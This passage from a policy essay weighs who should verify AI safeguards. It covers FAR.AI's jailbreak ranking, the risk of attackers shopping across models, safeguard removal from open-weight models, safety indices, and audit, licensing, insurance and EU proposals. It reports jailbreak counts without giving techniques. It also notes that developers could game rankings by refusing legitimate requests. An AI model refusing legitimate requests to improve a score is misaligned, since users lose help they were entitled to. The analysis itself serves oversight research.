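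Strict safeguards can put customers off. Anthropic passes some flagged requests from Fable 5 to a weaker model. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) includes the promise "We never silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models," so SpaceXAI seems to be courting customers who find such filters annoying.

Governments have more reason than most customers to care about safeguards, because they have to deal with the results of an attack. FAR.AI suggests governments make its Minimal Standard a condition of public contracts. This could influence a developer if the contracts were worth more than the cost of better safeguards. FAR.AI's launch post gives no example of a government that has done so.

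Investors would care about a ranking if weak safeguards threatened a company's value, for instance through lawsuits or a forced withdrawal of its main product. Insurers need scores that predict claims, and catastrophic misuse of AI is too rare for them to check this against past losses. Car insurers have had more past losses to check against. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, began rating how well cars protect the driver when only the front corner on the driver's side hits something. Carmakers responded by strengthening their designs, but mostly in the places the institute tested. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs, all of which had its top rating for the driver's side. Only one did well enough to earn that rating on both sides.

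A regulator can use a ranking to decide whom to examine first. FAR.AI proposes this to focus small testing budgets on the models and domains that most need scrutiny. The regulator would need staff who could confirm the result and the legal power to investigate. Governments react to public claims about jailbreaks, as the United States did when it cut off access to Fable 5 in June 2026. The following month, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks against Fable 5 but hundreds against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Officials could have used a comparison like this to see how Fable 5's safeguards measured up to its competitors', although a jailbreak of a more capable model may still be more dangerous.

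Press attention works best when the problem is easy to explain and the company can fix it quickly. OpenAI was the only company in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and it did so only after journalists revealed that the policy severely restricted criticism of the company. The press had exposed that particular document, so the connection between the coverage and its publication is fairly clear.

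A second case is less certain. In *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, published on July 17, Nolan (2025) criticized xAI for launching the model without a system card. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated August 20. xAI may have published the card in response to the criticism, or it may have planned to do so anyway. New EU duties for developers of general-purpose models had also taken effect on August 2.

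Safety staff can use a ranking to argue for more people and computing power. FAR.AI's standard helps them because it relies on defences that competitors already use, so managers can't easily reply that the problem has no solution. But this only works if a company has safety staff to make the argument and senior people who will listen. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reported no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Companies discuss such requests in private, so outsiders are unlikely to learn whether a ranking decided the outcome unless staff later talk about it.

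### Why the weakest model matters most

An attacker refused by one model can try another. Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists could "shop around" in this way. In *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, Antonia Juelich (2026) found evidence that members of Boko Haram had already used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to plan violent attacks.

Suppose an attacker tries four equally capable models. Two of them resist 99% of attackers, the third resists 80% and the fourth resists 40%. If the results are independent, the chance that all four resist is

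0.99 × 0.99 × 0.80 × 0.40 ≈ 0.314

so the attacker has a 68.6% chance of getting help from at least one. The table shows what happens when developers improve different models.

| Improvement | Attacker's chance of getting help somewhere |
|---|---|
| None | 68.6% |
| One of the best models goes from 99% to 100% | 68.3% |
| The worst model goes from 40% to 99% | 22.4% |
| Both weak models go to 99% | 3.9% |

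Perfecting the safeguards on one of the best models barely reduces the attacker's chance of success, while fixing those on the worst model cuts it by two-thirds. Most of the remaining danger then comes from the second-worst model, so the public gets the full benefit only if both weak developers improve.

The example understates how much the best safeguards matter. Trying several models takes time, and FAR.AI points out that attackers may give up or attract the attention of security staff along the way. A well-monitored model could therefore help catch someone who would have succeeded elsewhere. Attackers also lose a lot by settling for another model if the best-protected one is far better at finding software flaws.

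A ranking does the most good if it gets the lowest-ranked developers to improve, and an ordered list may not do that. The developer in first place can advertise its rank, but the one in last place may have customers who don't care about it. A pass mark puts more pressure on developers who fall below it. FAR.AI publishes both a ranking and a pass mark, the Minimal Standard, but the pass mark doesn't reflect partial progress. A developer that cut its universal jailbreaks from 385 to 20 would still fail. The cost of breaking each model can show that kind of improvement.

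### Models whose safeguards users can remove

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a serious problem for the weakest-model argument. If the attacker in the example could also download an equally capable model and remove its safeguards, the chance of getting help would be 100% however well the other four developers did.

FAR.AI reported in *Illusory Safety* (2025) that it had removed DeepSeek-R1's safeguards while preserving the quality of its answers. Attackers often don't need to remove the safeguards at all. Davies estimated in December 2025 that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Whitehead (2026) reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models also did worst in Gray Swan's tracker.

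Better safeguards on closed models are still useful while those models are more capable than open ones. If the best open model were six months behind Grok, strong safeguards on Grok could keep its newest abilities from most attackers for about six months. That period may be getting shorter. F5 Labs' *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap* (2026) describes open models catching up in ability but not in security.

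A ranking can't make a developer repair copies that people have already downloaded, but it could influence the next release. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave favoured filtering dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. A ranking would have to give credit for such filtering. A model that knows little about chemical weapons might comply with every request but give useless answers. FAR.AI's current test checks whether answers are detailed but not whether they are correct, so it could count detailed but incorrect answers as a successful jailbreak.

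### Restaurant grades and surgeons' report cards

The best-known evidence that public grades improve safety comes from restaurants. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began issuing hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows, with an A for an inspection score of 90 or more out of 100. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared the county with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. It found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%. Customers moving to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole drop, so Jin and Leslie concluded that restaurants had also become cleaner.

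The health result has not held up. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) repeated the analysis with more data and better methods. It found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before Los Angeles introduced the grades. Illness there was likely to fall anyway, and it fell similarly in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The rise in inspection scores is weaker evidence of better hygiene, because inspectors may have become more generous to restaurants just below an A.

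Surgeons' report cards had a worse effect. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) used records of elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994 to compare changes in these two states with changes elsewhere. After the reports appeared, surgeons in the two states operated on relatively healthier people. Bypass patients' hospital costs in the year before surgery, a rough measure of illness, fell by about 4 to 5% relative to other states.

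The report cards helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but overall costs rose and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest. The published death rates were adjusted for how ill patients were, but doctors could see risks that the adjustment missed and could avoid patients who had them. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did harm, at least in the short run, and left open whether they might do better in the long run.

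AI developers could respond much as the surgeons did. Just as a surgeon can decline a difficult patient, a developer can improve its result by refusing difficult but legitimate requests, such as a vaccine researcher's questions about a virus. FAR.AI doesn't yet measure such refusals. The restaurant studies also suggest that if harm falls after a ranking appears, the ranking may not be the cause.

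### Rankings of company conduct

Two older indices show how AI companies behave when someone grades them repeatedly. For its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade companies on matters such as risk assessment, governance and openness. The table compares the overall scores from December 2025 and July 2026, out of a maximum of 4.3.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
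|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |

The top three hardly moved, while the average of the other five fell from 1.08 to 0.84. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, and DeepSeek both failed in the summer of 2025 and rose to a D in December, but by July 2026 Z.ai had dropped to a D- and DeepSeek had failed again.

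Small changes in these scores may not reflect any change in what developers do. The institute added two indicators in 2026, on safety incidents and military use, and the panel shrank from eight reviewers to seven, one of them new. Reviewers also choose how much weight to give each indicator. The large drops in xAI's and DeepSeek's scores are harder to dismiss, though stricter grading could explain part of them.

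Meta, the only company to improve, also provides the clearest sign that the index changed a developer's behavior. In December the institute advised Meta to complete its survey of company practices, and Meta did so for the next edition. xAI answered the survey in December but not the next one. Meta's grade for sharing information rose from D- to D+, while xAI's fell from C to D. The survey exists only because of the index, so the index clearly led Meta to fill it in. But the institute scores companies partly on whether they answer the survey, so a company can gain credit without making its models any safer.

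Other improvements may have causes besides the ranking. Meta also published a more detailed safety framework, but so did several other companies. The Future of Life Institute connects this to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to dangerous limits. Anthropic still ranked first. If all the leaders weaken their commitments together, their order may not change, so a ranking does little to discourage any of them.

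Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index gives developers up to 100 points for what they disclose about their data, their models and how people use them. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 40 in December 2025. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked developers to submit reports. As with Meta's survey, this request led developers to reveal new information, which was relevant to about 17 of the 100 indicators on average.

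Part of the later fall came from changes to the test, which in 2025 added new indicators and included xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba for the first time. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. In Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, xAI earned nothing on the indicator for disclosing which products supply the most user data for training, because the answer recorded for it referred only in general terms to users' prompts and files.

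### What happened after FAR.AI's ranking

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said in July that FAR.AI's results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. He added that Google was always working on its safeguards. Anthropic credited its result to sustained investment. OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not respond to a request for comment.

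Shah has a point about severity, since FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal without rating how much it would help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's proposed severity scale, which Ferreira described in November, could allow such a rating. But a severity rating would have to be very lenient for 231 universal jailbreaks to count as unimportant, and Shah did not challenge that number in the published comments.

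SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on August 12, two weeks after the ranking. By the company's own measurements, standard jailbreaks succeeded 0.04% of the time, down from 0.73% for Grok 4.5. But harmful compliance on StrongREJECT, a public test, rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. The model card does not list FAR.AI among its evaluation partners or references.

These figures come from SpaceXAI's standard test, so they can't show whether Grok 4.6 fixes the weaknesses FAR.AI found in Grok 4.5. Grok 4.5 looked very secure on that test, yet 77% of the FAR.AI expert's candidates were universal jailbreaks against that model.

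Another test in the card almost reverses FAR.AI's order. SpaceXAI gave several companies' models harmful and ambiguous hacking requests, with the models' normal safeguards on. Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 35.7%. SpaceXAI designed the test and decided which requests a model should refuse, so GPT-5.6 Sol's higher rate may just mean that OpenAI considers more of those requests legitimate.

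In September SpaceXAI publicized a more favourable outside result. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) describes a test by the company LatchBio in which models had to spot dangerous biology tasks disguised as ordinary research. Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the dangerous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones, and no other model scored above 50% on both. The test is a useful addition to FAR.AI's because it corrects for excessive refusal. But biology was already Grok's strongest domain in FAR.AI's ranking, and the post does not cover explosives or hacking, where Grok had done badly. SpaceXAI promised more third-party evaluations but did not mention FAR.AI.

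The strongest sign of improvement comes from F5's ranking. In July F5 Labs (2026) gave Grok 4.3 a score of 16.25 for resistance to common attacks, and in August Grok 4.5 entered the table at the bottom. By late November Grok 4.7 was third with 93.31. F5 adds new attacks over time, so scores from different months aren't strictly comparable. Claude Sonnet 5's score, for example, rose from 93.08 to 98.00 over the same period. But changes of that size can't explain Grok's 77-point rise, so SpaceXAI has probably made Grok much better at resisting this kind of attack.

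FAR.AI's ranking may have contributed, but F5's own table, government pressure or work that SpaceXAI had already planned may have contributed too. The company was improving some safeguards before FAR.AI published anything. For example, FAR.AI's expert found universal biological jailbreaks against Grok 4.3 but none against Grok 4.5. If the ranking had come out between those two releases, many people would probably have credited it with the improvement. Davies had also reported large improvements at some developers in 2025, with the time needed to find a jailbreak rising from 10 minutes to seven hours within six months.

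The ranking is also unlikely to have shaped most of Grok 4.6. The model's training used data generated as late as June, and the companies had FAR.AI's final results for only a few weeks before the August release. SpaceXAI could have adjusted its filters in that time, but it had little chance to retrain the model. Grok 4.7 is more likely to reflect a response to the ranking.

Google's record is harder to follow. Gray Swan's November results for Gemini 4 Neon can't show whether Google improved its safeguards, because FAR.AI had tested Gemini 3.1 Pro differently. An earlier case suggests that a fix prompted by publicity may not last. FAR.AI credited its 2025 disclosure about harmful persuasion with prompting a fix in Gemini 2.5 Pro. When it repeated the test for *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic had improved further, but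 Gemini 3 Pro had lost its predecessor's gains.

FAR.AI could run both its July attacks and new ones on Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Neon to see whether the developers fixed more than the problems it had reported. To find out whether the ranking prompted any fixes, researchers could compare the ranked domains with similar ones that FAR.AI left out, or ask the companies for dated records of their decisions.

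### Could a ranking do harm?

Attackers can use a ranking to choose which model to try first. FAR.AI withheld the working jailbreaks, and a skilled attacker could easily identify the weak models without a ranking, but less skilled attackers gain more from the information. Publishing a ranking makes sense if it gets the developer to improve within weeks or months. If the developer does nothing, attackers keep the benefit, and the public gets only a warning that most people can't act on. FAR.AI's case for publishing therefore depends partly on whether the lowest-ranked models improve, which makes repeat tests especially important.

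Developers may also work on whatever the ranking measures and neglect the rest, as some carmakers did. FAR.AI can reduce this risk by changing its attacks, adding domains and testing harmless requests. These changes make scores harder to compare over time, so FAR.AI would also need to keep some of the old test. A ranking that covers only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats could still draw staff away from work on fraud or child safety. FAR.AI would reply that it began with some of the most severe dangers, and that developers have already spent the most on two of them.

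A good result can also create false confidence. FAR.AI calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", but a company is unlikely to include that warning in its advertisements. In December 2025 Davies reported that UK AISI had jailbroken every system it tested. System cards can create the same false confidence, but a ranking at least allows comparison with competitors. The danger grows if governments follow FAR.AI's suggestion and write the standard into contracts, because officials may then treat a pass as proof of security. They could instead require a pass before considering a model, and still commission a longer attack by skilled testers before using it for sensitive work.

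## Who appoints the verifier: laws, voluntary agreements and rival proposals

If a government buys only well-protected models, its policy affects just the developers that sell to it. Laws can cover every developer, but lawmakers have to decide who picks the outside checker and who can act if the checker finds a problem.

Two of the main state laws on frontier AI avoid both decisions. Neither requires a third-party audit, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York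 RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026).

Officials in these states will read what a company writes about its safeguards and hear about serious failures, but no outsider has to test whether the safeguards work. A commentary in Fortune (2026) objects that the companies building the models also decide what counts as passing. It points out that if Boeing found a structural problem in a plane, Boeing would not decide alone whether the plane was ready to fly.

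### Developers hire their own auditors

Six companies have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI business makes Grok. In September they signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that set no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates, which the White House published on December 3. By the end of December, each company must also form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

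The deadline for appointing auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards, which each company writes for itself. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the dated commitments covers what they may see or publish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a narrow contract with a small consultancy. Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, are not among the six. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), a report on the signing, reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

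Illinois has gone further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits start in 2028.

The value of such an audit depends on whether the auditor checks compliance or adequacy. Suppose a developer's framework calls for two weeks of jailbreak testing before each launch. A compliance auditor can catch a company that skips the testing, but will pass one that completes it even if two weeks is too short. A developer can also make compliance easier by promising less. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that four leading developers had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own.

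Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do both jobs. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit can support:

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Draw conclusions mainly about a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice, recommended as a starting point for all frontier developers |
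| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer of the company's claims for granted than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

If the accord's six signatories published the level of their audits, readers could tell a review of company documents from a real investigation. They would also need to know when a finding stops being valid. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when they no longer hold.

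If developers hire the auditors, work can start at once because no agency has to be set up first. Companies already share secrets under contract with financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers, and they could use similar contracts for AI auditors.

But a developer that chooses its auditor can choose a lenient one, as the polluting factories in Gujarat apparently did. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms that would stop companies from shopping around, and an accreditation scheme with separate endorsements for different specialties. An "auditor of auditors" could take accreditation away from firms that do poor work. The plan is reasonable, but it will come too late for the auditors that companies hire in December 2026.

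Auditors may also lack reliable methods. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal regulation includes third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) replied that the blueprint's most important requirements, including the audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that there is little agreement on the key risks or how they might arise. These objections apply most strongly to audits that declare a model safe. Auditors can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised and whether the version it tested is the one it sells.

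FAR.AI does not think voluntary audits are enough. It joined many other groups in signing a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), to ask for mandatory, independent audits and binding government safety standards. FAR.AI could win work from a law requiring audits, but a binding standard would also limit its freedom to decide what counts as a failure.

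### Governments license private verifiers

In a second group of proposals, private organizations still do the checking, but the government sets the goal and decides who is qualified. Under what the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls "regulatory markets", developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses and holds to account. Dean Ball, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, has argued for a version called "private governance", which he compares to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

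Fathom calls the licensed bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs). *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, published by Fathom, explains that the government would define how safe a system has to be, and IVOs would test whether it is, using their own tools and methods. The model's developer would do neither. Supporters argue that legislators understand frontier AI less well than the companies do, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. An IVO could adopt a better jailbreak test without waiting for a new law.

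Several states have considered the idea:

- **California:** SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body. It failed in 2026.
- **Virginia:** A state commission is studying IVOs.
- **Connecticut:** A law passed in spring 2026 creates a pilot lasting several years, in which the state may approve up to five IVOs. A company can use their certification to help its case in court, but the certification won't protect it completely.

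Schemes like Connecticut's are voluntary, so the state has to offer developers something in return for taking part, such as legal protection. But if an IVO wrongly certifies a dangerous product, that protection would make it harder for the people the product harms to win damages. Fathom supports voluntary certification for ordinary harms to people and property, but thinks it should be mandatory for catastrophic risks.

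Congress has considered a mandatory version. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. They introduced its successor, the FRONTIER Act, in July with four co-sponsors, two from each party. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill as pending in a House committee.

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July bill placed the heaviest duties on "very large" developers, those that over the previous 36 months had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire an IVO licensed by a new official in the Commerce Department. The IVO could see unredacted records at any time. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would report to the developer and the official at the same time, every six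 months. The developer would therefore have no chance to negotiate over a report before the government saw it.

The IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. Developers in the next tier down would only need an annual audit of whether they followed their own frameworks. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could go to court, and could also demand a hearing where the Secretary would have to justify the order.

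The bill also set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a single violation lasting a year could cost $365 million. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*).

The July bill's definition of "adequate" is a weakness, because an IVO would have to decide whether "a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk". It would have to forecast the benefits as well as the dangers, so a very useful model could pass with weaker safeguards than a less useful one. Two honest IVOs could easily disagree about the same model, and a developer would have a reason to hire the more optimistic one.

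Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on November 19 and promised the full text later, Targeted News Service reported, so some of the July details may have changed. The revision still relies on IVOs and lets the government block dangerous models, but it contains no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. It also leaves stronger state laws in force. The July bill would have stopped states from adding their own audit requirements, and its official summary named the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of its targets. The change matters most in Illinois, where the July bill could have blocked audits before they began. Obernolte is still talking to Trahan but has not formally joined the new bill.

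Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on IVOs but gives the government more control. Developers would need government approval before releasing an advanced model, whereas under the July version of FRONTIER they could launch unless the government stopped them. Delays under MONITOR would therefore hold up the developer's release, which gives it more reason to cooperate with testers but also makes a slow or understaffed verifier a much bigger problem.

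The Institute for Law & AI objects to IVOs mainly because developers would typically choose and pay them. A licence alone does not solve this problem, as Gujarat's licensed auditors showed. An IVO that goes easy on a client soon gets its contract renewed, but would lose its licence much later, if at all.

Supporters can reply that governments could fix the payment system without giving up on private verifiers. In June Anthropic proposed pooled funding and protections against shopping for lenient evaluators. The milder FRONTIER bill, in July, called for the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to report each year on how independent IVOs were. Those reports would reveal problems, but someone else would have to act on them.

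The number of IVOs creates a harder problem. If there are only five, a regulator may hesitate to revoke one's licence because the other four would have to take on its work. But developers can look for the most lenient one if there are many. Fathom accepts that a competitive market suits voluntary certification better than mandatory certification. This weakens one of the main arguments for IVOs for catastrophic risk, which is that competition will produce better tests.

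### Government staff run the tests

Under the third model, the government does the testing itself. UK AISI and US CAISI already test frontier models, but mostly with the developers' consent. In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their models for 30 days before release, as the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (2026) explains. Later that month a House committee advanced Obernolte's bill to put CAISI into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Without such a law, a president can reorganize or close CAISI much more easily.

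The word "voluntary" understates the government's power. When the government cut off access to Claude Fable 5 that month, it relied on export controls, which Congress did not write to test AI safeguards. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. Developers can't prepare for it as they could for a published test with a known pass mark.

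The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft published by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before public release or internal use. METR warned that some of the dangers it studied may arise before launch, a period these tests would cover. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities. Hashim and colleagues consider the act the strongest of the three bills, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately.

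| Bill | Who checks the models | What the government could do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set binding standards, block release and limit the growth of abilities | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs | Refuse the approval a model needs before release | New Senate bill |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | IVOs | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards | Summary published, full text promised |

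None of these bills is law, and any that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

UK AISI's record, including its repeated jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, is the best evidence that government testers can do this work. They have no contract to lose, and under a law like the SAFE AI Act they would not need a company's goodwill to get access. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls CAISI an obvious choice to decide whether a model is safe to release, though it also considers IVOs a strong option.

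The people who decide can still have political reasons to favour or punish a company. A president might want to help an ally or a national champion, and officials might hide a bad result to avoid embarrassment. Secrecy makes this hard to detect. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) shows how little the public can learn about the current system. Governments also make technical mistakes, as UK AISI did in its July hacking test.

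Lawmakers can reduce the political risk by making officials explain their decisions. The July FRONTIER bill would have required officials to state the basis for each emergency order and the conditions for lifting it, and would have let developers challenge the orders in court. A government testing law could use the same rules and also require a public summary of each result. UK AISI's detailed report on its own incident shows that a government body can be open about its failures, though it published the report by choice. It is harder to see how rules would protect a testing agency from budget cuts.

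### Insurers check because they would have to pay

The Institute for Law & AI wants a law that requires developers to carry liability insurance. Insurers would assess the developers' risks, and an insurer that accepted a false safety claim would lose its own money.

Suppose an insurer agrees to cover up to $10 billion of damage from misuse of a model. The developer says its safeguards reduce the chance of a claim that large to 0.1% a year. If that is right, the insurer's expected loss is $10 million a year, so it charges somewhat more than that. If the safeguards are weak and the true chance is 1%, the expected loss is $100 million a year. The insurer therefore has a strong reason to spend several million dollars on jailbreak testing before it sets the price. If the tests go badly, it can charge more, demand better filters or refuse to cover the model.

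Car insurance is the usual precedent. Another essay from the Institute for Law & AI, whose author works for an AI insurance start-up, argues that insurers lower risks to make premiums more affordable and cut their own losses. Car insurers, for example, pay for safety training and monitor how customers drive.

But a car insurer soon finds out if it has set the price too low, while a catastrophic misuse of AI may not happen for decades. If the true chance of a claim is 1% a year, the chance of getting through ten years without one is

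0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

An insurer that accepted the developer's figure of 0.1% would therefore have about a 90% chance of collecting premiums for ten years without paying out. It could charge less than its careful competitors and take their customers. Its managers might have left by the time the mistake became obvious. Competition among insurers would then reward leniency, just as it can among auditors.

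Insurers also lose nothing beyond the policy limit. If an attack causes $100 billion of damage and the policy covers $10 billion, the insurer has no financial reason to care about the other $90 billion. The insurer also pays only if the developer is legally responsible, and when someone uses a jailbroken model in an attack, a court may blame the attacker instead. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that SB 53 does not focus on making companies liable for harm caused by their AI, unlike SB 1047, an earlier bill vetoed by California's governor. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, but it is not clear that this would cover misuse by a customer. A law requiring insurance would also have to settle who is responsible when safeguards fail.

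Insurers are moving in the opposite direction. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Another insurer said the technology seems too much of a "black box" to establish who is liable. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* gives the related reason that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised controls exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. These examples mostly concern businesses that use AI, but an insurer of frontier developers would need the same kind of information about far larger risks.

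AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes raising the money through catastrophe bonds. A developer would set up a separate legal entity to sell the bonds to investors and keep their money in safe assets. The developer would make regular payments to the investors, much like insurance premiums. If a defined catastrophe occurred, the investors would lose their money, which would go towards paying for the damage. Regulators could require these bonds as a condition of a licence, under rules similar to those for nuclear plants and offshore drilling.

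Because the bond money is set aside in advance, a disaster could not bankrupt an insurer before it paid. Investors would also want evidence about safeguards before buying a bond. But they would face the same shortage of data on past losses, and they too could collect payments for years on a bond whose risk they had misjudged.

An insurer would still need evaluators who can find jailbreaks, and they might come from the same few firms and nonprofits that developers use now. But the insurer would choose and pay them, and would want to hear bad news. CSIS recommends licensed IVOs partly because insurers need someone to verify the facts. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments take a smaller first step and buy only from frontier AI companies whose insurance explicitly covers AI risks.

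### The EU requires outside evaluation but lets developers choose

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks. One way developers can show that they comply is to follow the EU's Code of Practice, which Koivula and Tlaie note sets out when independent assessment is required. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but companies that don't sign must still meet the law in some other way.

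A developer that has signed the Code must normally use qualified, independent outside evaluators as well as its own, and it finds and appoints the outside ones itself. There are two main exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough. It can also skip it if it searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

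This flexibility lets outside evaluators spend their time on the models that differ most from their predecessors, and smaller developers don't have to cancel a launch when no biology expert is available. The EU could also apply the requirement without first building a licensing system. Developers can hire whichever firm, nonprofit or university team knows most about the risk.

But the exceptions could apply to many of the cases that matter. Few evaluators can test biological safeguards, and a developer that offers a short testing window, low pay or strict secrecy terms will find even fewer. It could then truthfully report that no qualified evaluator was available. The other exception depends on how similar two models are, and a developer that wants to launch quickly has a reason to stress the similarities. GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, for example, might look similar on many tests but respond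 differently to a new jailbreak.

The AI Office can challenge these judgements by requesting information, evaluating a model itself or appointing independent experts to do so. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. If FAR.AI's consortium, which works for the office, finds a universal jailbreak against a model whose developer claimed an exception, the office will have evidence that does not come from the developer or anyone the developer pays.

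The public may not hear about it, because developers send their detailed safety reports to the AI Office and can publish much less. The EU could answer part of this criticism by publishing how often developers use each exception, without revealing secrets about jailbreaks.

### The models side by side

The table compares the five models and nonprofits that work uninvited, as FAR.AI does when it produces its ranking. For untried proposals, the table shows what would probably happen.

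| Who appoints the verifier | Expertise | Access | Independence | Speed | Power to compel | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
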